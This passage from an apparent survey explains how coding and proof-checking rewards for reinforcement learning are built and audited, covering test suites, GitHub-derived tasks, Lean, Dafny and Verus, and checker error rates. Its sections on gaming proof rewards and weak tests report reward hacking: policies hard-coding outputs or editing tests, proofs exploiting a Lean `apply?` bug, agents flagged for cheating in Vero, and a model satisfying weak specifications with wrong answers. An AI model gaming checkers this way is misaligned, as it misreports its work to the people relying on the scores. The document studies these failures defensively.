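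Later work checks test suites against the large archives of submissions, already marked right or wrong, on programming contest websites. *CodeContests+* (2025) samples up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and reports what share of each the tests classify correctly. Tests that reject correct submissions are probably faulty, and tests that accept incorrect ones probably leave some case out. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) uses the same two measures on programs written by models, which are closer to the programs that tests check during training.

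Some researchers now train models to find inputs that break a program. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) states that the reference solution must pass such a test and that plausible wrong programs should fail it. Without the first requirement, a model could make any program fail by writing a test that expects a wrong answer. *CodeHacker* (2026), which attacks contest solutions, filters out inputs that violate a problem's rules, for the same reason as EvalPlus. The agent in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) writes input generators and is rewarded for a valid input on which candidate solutions behave differently. If the problem has one right answer, at least one of the candidates must be wrong, as when two compilers disagree, but identifying which one requires a reference.

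In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both the code and its tests. The model kept improving its programs for more than 20 rounds of writing and testing, although training had covered only three. Such tests can catch slips, but they repeat the model's misunderstandings of the task. If a model treats removing duplicates as part of sorting, it will write a function that removes them and then a test that checks that they are gone.

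A policy that can read the tests may not need to solve the task. It can write a function that returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], [4, 5] for [5, 4] and an empty list for anything else. If it can edit the test files, it doesn't even need to write that function. Developers therefore hide the tests that decide the reward. This stops the policy from copying answers, but it doesn't make a weak suite stronger, because the function that drops duplicates passes even if the policy never saw the tests. Fresh inputs add some protection. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, explains that LiveCodeBench pairs each contest problem's input generator with a reference solution, so evaluators can draw new tests at any time.

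### Turning pull requests into tasks

Contest problems come with precise statements. Most software work consists of changing a large program that already exists, and tasks of this kind usually come from GitHub, where programmers publish code. Someone reports a bug in an *issue*, and a programmer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change that often contains new tests as well as the fix. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how they converted pull requests into tasks on a large scale:

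1. A language model separates the fix from the tests. Pull requests without tests drop out.
2. The system takes the code as it was before the fix and adds the new tests.
3. An agent installs the software that the project depends on and writes a script that returns pass or fail. The script runs the project's own tests or, if those are hard to start, tests that the agent writes.
4. The system runs the script on the code without the fix, where it must fail, and on the code with the fix, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the agent revises the script.

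The revisions raised the share of pull requests that yielded a working task from 82.6% to 94%. However, a script can meet both conditions in the last step without running the program, just by searching the source files for a line that the fix adds. Chen and colleagues have a model read every script and reject those that do this. On a trial set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases before the rejections and 77.8% after. The researchers selected about a million of 33.3 million pull requests and ended up with 807,693 tasks in many programming languages.

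During training, the policy sees the issue and the unrepaired code, and earns the reward if its own change passes the script. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it are called *fail-to-pass* tests. Many task sets also include *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass before the fix and must still pass after it, to catch changes that repair one feature but break another.

Tests from real projects were already a workable reward in 2025. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built *R2E-Gym*, a set of more than 8,100 tasks drawn from commits, using models to generate tests and to write an issue from each commit. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,500 of these tasks, with a reward of 1 if the code passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Over 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened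 set of GitHub issues, rose from 23% to 42%. It reached 59% when the model made 16 attempts per issue and a combination of generated tests and a model judge picked one. Jain and colleagues report 34.4% from fine-tuning a model on recorded attempts at R2E-Gym tasks, but the training recipes differed, so the gap isn't a clean measure of what the tests contributed.

The DeepSWE team did not train on rollouts that ran out of time or steps, even if their code passed the tests. An agent sometimes reaches a correct fix without noticing and keeps editing files at random, and rewarding that rollout would also reinforce the random editing.

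The team also tried SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, two other sets of repository tasks, but got little improvement, often because every attempt in a group failed. Together AI attributed R2E-Gym's success to its better range of difficulty. But a task can also remain unsolved because its tests reject correct solutions.

### When the instruction and the tests disagree

If tests fail before a fix and pass after it, they have classified two programs correctly, one wrong and one right. This is a much weaker check than the one in CodeContests+, which samples a hundred of each. It also doesn't show whether the tests would accept a correct fix that looks different from the original.

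*The Verification Horizon* gives examples from tasks built this way. One instruction was only "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another referred the reader to a private Slack channel. A third was to make a package import properly without an optional component, but the tests only checked plasma physics calculations. In a fourth task, the tests required a message containing the original programmer's typo.

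To filter out such tasks, the Qwen Team built an agent that judges their quality. It reads the instruction and the tests, explores the code, runs commands, and gives separate verdicts on whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Taking approval as the positive verdict, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that the humans shared, and recall is the share of the humans' approvals that the judge found (all in percent):

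| Judge | Clarity: precision | Clarity: recall | Match: precision | Match: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5 | 92.2 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| ... with examples | 100.0 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| ... with examples and the original fix | 100.0 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 87.2 |

The judge is reliable at assessing clarity but much less reliable at assessing whether the instruction matches the tests, where roughly a quarter of its approvals were wrong. Showing it the original fix gave the best balance of precision and recall on this match, but precision was higher without the fix. Precision matters more when removing bad tasks from a collection that has plenty to spare.

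Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks instead of the unfiltered ones improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two harder sets of repository tasks, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows this in training curves and doesn't give figures for the size of the gain. It also found that poor-quality tasks were much more common among tasks that a model never solved.

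Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, obtained firmer evidence by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined the individual assertions in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. When either model suspected that an assertion would reject correct work, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the original in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The researchers counted a task as faulty if its tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. Whether a fix is reasonable was still a matter of judgment. In a sample of 45 suspect assertions, two of the researchers both agreed with the models on 33.

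This procedure identifies the assertion at fault, so the researchers could sometimes repair a task by adding the missing requirement to its instruction. Adding one sentence raised one task from zero successes in eight attempts to seven. But only 184 of 588 repaired tasks passed a second audit, and the researchers removed the rest.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. A more common remedy, which takes less work, is to drop the tasks that a model never solves. In the original training set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Yet replacing the never-solved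 tasks with others from the same pool brought no gain. A task with no successes provides no learning signal for GRPO, so removing it saves computing time. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves remain in the training set and continue to affect the policy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the tests stricter. They collected inputs that exposed wrong fixes the existing tests had missed, and turned these inputs into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. Training with the stricter tests made no detectable difference to later scores. However, the new tests caught only about a quarter of the known wrong fixes, and the rest still earned the full reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a thorough suite would do.

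## Proof checkers, and whether the formal statement says what was meant

When a policy submits a proof along with `sort_list`, the checker has to follow the proof step by step. Lean does this with a form of type checking. A Rust compiler makes sure that a function declared to return a list does return one. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a proof is a *term*, a piece of code, of that type. This is a complete proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

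```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement is `q ∧ p`, and the proof after `:=` is a pair containing the two halves of the assumption `h` in reverse order. Lean accepts the pair because `h.2` has type `q` and `h.1` has type `p`, and it would reject the halves in their original order. Similarly, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, and a proof about all lists is a function that takes any list and returns a proof about that list.

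People and models rarely write long proofs in this form. Instead, they write *tactics*, which are commands such as `simp` (simplify the goal), and Lean runs the tactics to build the term. The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean, then checks every step of the finished term. Tactics are complicated and sometimes faulty, but nobody has to trust them because the kernel rejects any invalid term they build.

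The kernel only establishes that the term proves the formal statement. Suppose someone specifies `sort_list` by requiring that the output be in order, and nothing more:

```lean
def sortList (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sorted : ∀ xs, (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

An empty list is always in order, so the kernel is right to accept this proof. As in the property-based test, the statement also needs the second condition:

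```lean
∀ xs, (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sortList xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that the output is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input, so the function above no longer has a proof. The new statement still allows a function that tries every ordering of the list until it finds one in order, which could take decades for 20 numbers.

### Dafny, Verus and the trusted base

Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. A programmer states *preconditions*, which must hold when a function starts, and *postconditions*, which must hold when it ends. The tool works out what must be true for the program to meet them and passes these *proof obligations* to an automatic solver, usually Z3.

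Suppose a loop searches an array for a number x, and the postcondition requires it to return the first position where x occurs. The solver can't follow a loop through an unknown number of passes, so somebody has to add a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds after every pass. Here the invariant is that no position visited so far contains x. The obligations are that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, that it implies the postcondition when the loop stops, that the loop stops, and that the loop never reads outside the array.

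For each obligation, the tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the obligation holds. If the solver runs out of time, the tool rejects the program, even though it may well be correct. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes a trade-off in which solvers make proofs quicker to write, while proof assistants like Lean can express a wider range of reasoning.

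The two kinds also differ in their *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a verdict to mean what it claims:

| | Lean | Dafny or Verus |
|---|---|---|
| What people must read | The theorem and the definitions it uses | The preconditions and postconditions |
| What prepares the question | The part of Lean that turns source text into terms | The translation of the program and specification into solver queries |
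| What gives the verdict | The kernel | The solver |
| What can bypass the check | `sorry`, added axioms, `native_decide` | `assume`, added axioms, functions marked as exempt |

The entries in the last row are language features. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and `assume` tells the solver to take a condition as given. `native_decide` proves a statement by compiling and running a program. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, warn that this adds the whole Lean compiler to the trusted base, and that compiler bugs have already led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement can be proved.

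### Certificates for a solver's answers

When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can test it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that z3 has had dozens of bugs that made such answers unreliable. He proposes making the solver write a *certificate*, a list of steps that a much simpler program can check.

Consider four conditions on two yes-or-no variables:

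1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate that no assignment meets all four conditions needs two steps, numbered 5 and 6. Step 5 derives "x" from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 derives a contradiction from step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 then fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for anything.

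Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write the checkers and prove them correct. Most certificate formats have two checkers, one generated from definitions in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust that Verus verified. Verus relied on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, so the agents ran the checkers on z3's answers from that verification. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Three of these packages were the checkers, and the other 17 were examples that Philipp or an agent had written, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary Verus code would pass. The work also exposed wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from z3 and other solvers, and faults in three existing proof checkers.

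The agents' own tests missed serious mistakes. One version of a checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected because two exit calls were swapped. It still passed verification because its proof didn't cover the lines that print the verdict. Another program, which checks that a query matches what Verus was meant to produce, reported full success through six rounds of independent review, although four of them found holes, including one that let a false query pass as certified.

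Certificates remove z3 from the trusted base, but the base still includes the specifications and Verus's translation of Rust into its internal languages. Philipp froze each specification after review so that the agents implementing it couldn't weaken it. He acknowledges that a frozen specification can still be wrong.

### Training on a proof checker's verdict

The simplest way to train a prover is *whole-proof generation*, in which the policy writes a complete proof and is rewarded if Lean accepts it. Developers also use the checker after training, to pick a valid proof out of many attempts. Tan reports that one system, Goedel-Prover, tried up to 25,600 proofs for its hardest problems.

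*Step-by-step search* relies on Lean's reports of what remains to be proved after each tactic. The model proposes several tactics, and a search program follows promising branches and backs out of dead ends. DeepSeek-Prover worked this way. Its successor, DeepSeek-Prover V2, split a problem into smaller statements and proved each separately.

Both methods need a supply of statements to prove. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dong and Ma in which a model poses its own conjectures and tries to prove them. Lean can check the proofs but not whether a conjecture was worth posing. A model rewarded for every proof could pose only trivial theorems, so such a system also has to favor conjectures that it can only just prove.

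Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level in 2025. Tan also cites Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. Work has since moved on to open problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of its Astra model, which had also formalized each argument in Lean. The following month, OpenAI said another model had taken 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formalizing used to be far slower, and Tan recalls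 that a team of experts once spent a month just stating the key theorem of a recent result in Lean.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

There are far fewer verified programs to learn from than formal mathematical proofs, and a model that has to write both a program and its proof usually fails. With a pass-or-fail reward, most groups of rollouts would then provide no signal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, instead gave credit for the share of proof obligations that an attempt met:

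$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the kinds of obligation in the task, $r_c$ is the share of that kind proved, and $w_c$ is its weight. When the model writes both the code and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, while preconditions and safety conditions such as array bounds have a weight of 0.5. The researchers counted the obligations in advance, so a policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`.

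A fully verified program earns a bonus of 2 on top of $\Omega$. An attempt that changes the specification loses 1 point and forfeits the bonus, and one that assumes something that needed proof loses 3 points. An honest partial attempt therefore scores between 0 and 1, and never less than an attempt that cheats. An agent that never submits anything gets -1.5, because otherwise a policy that was likely to fail might learn to submit nothing.

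As with CodeRL's four levels, partial credit can still favor the wrong program. Suppose the only obligations for `sort_list` are its two postconditions. A function that returns its input unchanged provably returns a permutation, so it scores 0.5. A correct sorting function whose loops lack invariants scores 0, because the solver can't prove either postcondition. To partly remedy this, Ma and colleagues first trained a separate model only to write proof annotations such as invariants, then froze it. During training on code, this model rewrites the annotations of each submission, and the policy receives the higher of the original and rewritten versions' scores. If the model finds the missing invariants, the correct function scores 3.

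The researchers compared training signals on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, using a 35-billion-parameter model. The figures are the percentages of held-out tasks that passed both Dafny and the audit for cheating:

| Training signal | Writing the proof only | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
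| Pass or fail | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Share of obligations, plus bonus | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit made a large difference only when the model also had to write the code. The score on that task was 88.7% without the specialist, so most of the advantage came from the reward itself. All the trained models' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported whichever checkpoint did best on the held-out tasks. The model's success rate on Verus programs, which it had never seen in training, is better evidence of general skill. It rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

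Ma and colleagues also used SWE-Proof, which pairs GitHub issues with specifications for Nagini, a tool that verifies Python programs. The agent had to repair the repository and also write a small verified program that captured the behavior the issue called for. The proof covered only the small program. With the specialist's help, the share of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of small programs that verified rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. These are the best figures for each measure, so in the evaluation where 88.1% of the programs verified, more than 15% of issues had a verified program but a failed repair.

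### Proving a whole repository

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects translated from real software, with a total of 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, but it was often still writing proofs when time ran out, so more time might have narrowed the gap. Stronger models have appeared since.

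GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but those it left unproved were mostly the hardest, and they often depended on the same missing invariants. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left. In the projects that agents completed, auxiliary theorems made up over 70% of the lines of proof in a typical solution, and almost all solutions reused some of these theorems across several specifications.

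In Ye and colleagues' bank ledger example, one specification requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. That specification alone would allow a function that creates the account and deletes all the others. When translating Python projects, Ye and colleagues therefore required several interacting specifications for each function and reviewed all of them by hand.

Some agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In the five cases the researchers examined, this let the agents prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. The new programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

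### Weak and contradictory specifications

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks adapted from programming contests, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. He then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. In one, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model returned 0, which is wrong. In another, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. This gives the right answer, but rewarding it teaches the model only to look for such helpers. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from these shortcuts.

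Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, hard enough and not too revealing. On these, the small model's reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% before falling back to 9.7%. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower figures don't measure the effect of weak specifications alone. Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of tasks it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% was the smaller model's final score with a single attempt.

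A formal statement can also be *vacuous*, which means that its assumptions can never all be true. For example, a theorem might claim that `sort_list` works on every list whose length is less than zero. No such list exists, so the theorem is true of any function. Real cases are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, about the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but it did not exclude 0, which counts as a period of every sequence under the definition used. Its assumptions therefore contradicted each other.

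Ye and colleagues' benchmark lets agents report such faults. An agent that can't meet a specification may submit a proof that no program could meet it, or that several specifications conflict. This uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed, but it can't show that a specification is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to meet.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

*Autoformalization* is machine translation of informal mathematics into formal statements. A common check is to have a model translate the result back into English and compare it with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case where this check failed. The back-translation of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, looked faithful, but a review of the proof showed that the assumptions contradicted one another.

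The project then added a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still compiles. A proof that works for any conclusion most likely relies on contradictory assumptions. The test would catch the theorem about lists of negative length, but it would accept the theorem that `sort_list` returns numbers in order, because that proof would not compile with a different conclusion.

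Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for translation faults on 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 2 - 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and it defines division by zero as 0. A statement that relies on either convention may not mean what its author intended, or it may be harmless because of a condition elsewhere.

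Of the findings, 398 come with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of these come from one set, ProverBench, where 199 statements appeared as axioms. A solver can "prove" such a statement by citing it. The 13 versions also overlap heavily, so neither total gives an error rate for Lean benchmarks in general.

Such faults can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had proven faults and were impossible to solve as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. But the provers' scores fell on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired statements that were too weak. A benchmark containing both kinds of fault can therefore produce a plausible overall score even when the results on many individual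 problems are wrong.

Language models can help find faults that mechanical checks miss, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems the researchers selected for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct. An unexpectedly easy proof sometimes exposes a fault too. The prover Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 because the Lean statement was weaker than the question Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

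Translation errors also matter when a program uses Lean to decide whether an ordinary answer is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Since the kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs, the most likely source of these errors is the translation.

### Whether a policy can game a proof reward

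Gupta and Joshi argue that formal proofs can be gamed too, because the kernel certifies only the formal statement. They are responding to a claim in one survey that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Tan's model earned full rewards for useless programs without tricking Dafny, which supports their argument.

Grading programs have also had loopholes. Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug let it report success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Three proofs don't show that training had led the model to exploit the bug regularly, but a grader that counted them as correct would have rewarded doing so.

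Agents look for shortcuts even when nobody is training them on the task. In Vero, 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved were counted as failures because the grader rejected its solution as cheating. The grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project and allows only approved axioms. It also checks for definitions that make proofs trivial or that make the running program differ from the one in the proof. This last check partly relies on a model judge, so some rejections may be mistaken.

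No policy in these cases got the kernel to accept an invalid proof. So the claim holds fairly well for Lean's kernel, but not for a reward that also depends on a specification and a grading program. It is weaker still for Dafny and Verus, where a wrong answer from the solver is enough to verify a false statement.

Some loopholes are easy to close. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a current version of Lean and listing every axiom a proof depends on. They also advise against marking unsolved problems with `sorry`, because later code can then cite the problem as if it were a proven theorem. Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword records the statement without making it available to cite. The Lean community has released a grading program called comparator that limits which axioms a proof can use and forbids risky tactics such as `native_decide`.

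### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI released Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs, and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

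The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. A kernel would reject such an error in a formal proof, but in an unformalized manuscript a reader has to find it by following the argument line by line. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

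Each of the ten results from August had a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) points to the absence of `sorry` from the files as a sign that Lean had verified every step. That rules out placeholders for missing proofs, but a proof can still depend on an added axiom, and a reader still has to compare each Lean theorem, including its definitions, with the claim in the manuscript. This comparison is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

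OpenAI also revised 14 of the October manuscripts, and some of the revisions corrected statements and hypotheses. Lean's kernel would have caught these errors only if the faulty statement had no valid proof. It accepts a theorem with the wrong hypotheses if the proof is valid, so somebody who knows the subject has to notice that it is not the theorem the manuscript claims.

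## Measuring how often a checker is wrong, and reading a pass rate

A checker that gives the right verdict 95% of the time can still be wrong about half the work it passes. Suppose a policy makes 2,000 attempts at programming tasks and only 100 of them are correct. The checker passes 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 5% of correct ones. It therefore passes 95 of the 100 correct attempts and 95 of the 1,900 wrong ones, so half of its 190 passes are wrong.

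Let $c$ be the share of attempts that are correct. FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass, and TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of correct attempts that pass. The share of passes that are correct is then

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot c}{\text{TPR}\cdot c+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-c)}$$

The same checker, with 5% errors of each kind, looks very different at different values of $c$:

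| Attempts that are correct | Passes that are wrong | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

Passes need to be rechecked on tasks that a policy rarely solves. Once the policy solves nearly every task, most passes are sound, but about a third of the work marked as failing is correct.

### Auditing a checker

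Nobody can read the two error rates off the verdicts themselves. An audit estimates them by comparing a sample of verdicts with better ones:

1. Sample the policy's own outputs on the tasks it will face, drawing separately from passes and rejections.
2. Compare each verdict with a stronger reference, such as a much larger test suite or a program known to be correct.
3. Have people settle the disagreements, and check some of the agreements too.
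4. Calculate both error rates, with intervals.
5. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

Suppose a checker passes 3,000 of 10,000 rollouts, and auditors examine 200 passes and 200 rejections. They find that 40 of the passes are wrong and 10 of the rejections are correct work. Scaled to all 10,000 rollouts, that is about 600 wrong passes and 350 wrong rejections. The policy produced about 2,750 correct attempts (2,400 that passed and 350 that didn't) and 7,250 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 600/7,250, or 8.3%, and the false-negative rate is 350/2,750, or 12.7%. An auditor who reported the raw shares, 20% and 5%, as the error rates would wrongly conclude that the checker is more likely to pass a wrong attempt than to reject a correct one.

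These estimates are rough. For 10 errors in 200, the 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. Even if the estimate of 600 wrong passes were exact, the false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%.

The reference used to measure a checker's errors can also be wrong. While training a model on the original MBPP tests, Zhang collected 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the hundred or so tests added per task. An audit under written rules, with people deciding disputed cases, confirmed only 47.6% of them as wrong. Counting every failure on the added tests as a false positive would have given about twice as many false positives as the audit confirmed.

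For changes to real software, auditors often use the original programmer's fix as the reference. Comparing the text of the two fixes isn't enough. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' patches. Running both versions on the same inputs is better, but a difference in behavior may still be harmless if the task didn't specify that behavior.

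Wu and colleagues recommend keeping an "uncertain" category instead of forcing every case into right or wrong. This category can be large. Zhang and colleagues audited 1,854 distinct patches that had passed tests from their audited SWE-Gym tasks. They confirmed 26.1% as wrong and could not settle another 37.3%. If the settled verdicts are right, between 26% and 63% of the patches are wrong.

A small audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) follows most of the steps. Two annotators judged 200 cases, half of them expected to be valid, without knowing the labels, and agreed on 96% before settling their differences. Against the final judgments, the checker made two false positives and two false negatives, a rate of 2% each. With so few cases, each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. If only 5% of a policy's attempts were correct,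 a 2% false-positive rate would make 28% of passes wrong, and a 7% rate would make 58% wrong. The invalid cases were deliberate alterations, which may be easier or harder to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

The programs that run an audit need checking too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) describes a script that applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Wu and colleagues recall an older PHP benchmark that partly used the patched interpreter to judge the interpreter's own tests.

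Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. They cite a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It is still mostly a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers also reject a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models.

### Which way each kind of checker errs

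One minus both error rates gives the *Youden index*, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes wrong work as often as correct work. Besides the audit of scientific tasks, Gupta and Joshi's survey supplies these measurements:

| Checker | Work it judged | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
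| Model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Checker for scientific tasks | 100 valid and 100 invalid cases | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.96 |

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. A policy in training can often learn which wrong answers a judge accepts. With formal proofs, most errors are in the statements being proved.

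Most errors made by rule-based checkers for mathematics are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, across several datasets, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, that share falls to between 35% and 58%.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found out which correct answers get lost. She started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so nobody has to adjudicate. She scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle:

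| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, has two settings that disagreed on half of the rewrites, so a score in mathematics can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report. Stray spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult notation, caused 93% of the failures under the setting for LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. A few lines of code could fix most of these failures.

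The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on some inputs because it crashed, timed out or could not read the answer. A training system would probably give these a reward of 0, as it would a wrong answer. Because the two problems need different fixes, Xin recommends reporting how often a checker returns any verdict.

The cascade also produced false positives that depended on the size of the reference answer, a pattern that an average would hide. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the cascade accepted 16% of them overall, rejecting all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepting all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more.

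Xin invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rarer notation. Without them, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer, which contradicts her statement that the order stays the same. Real policies also produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others, so these figures are more useful for finding faults than for predicting the false-negative rate in training.

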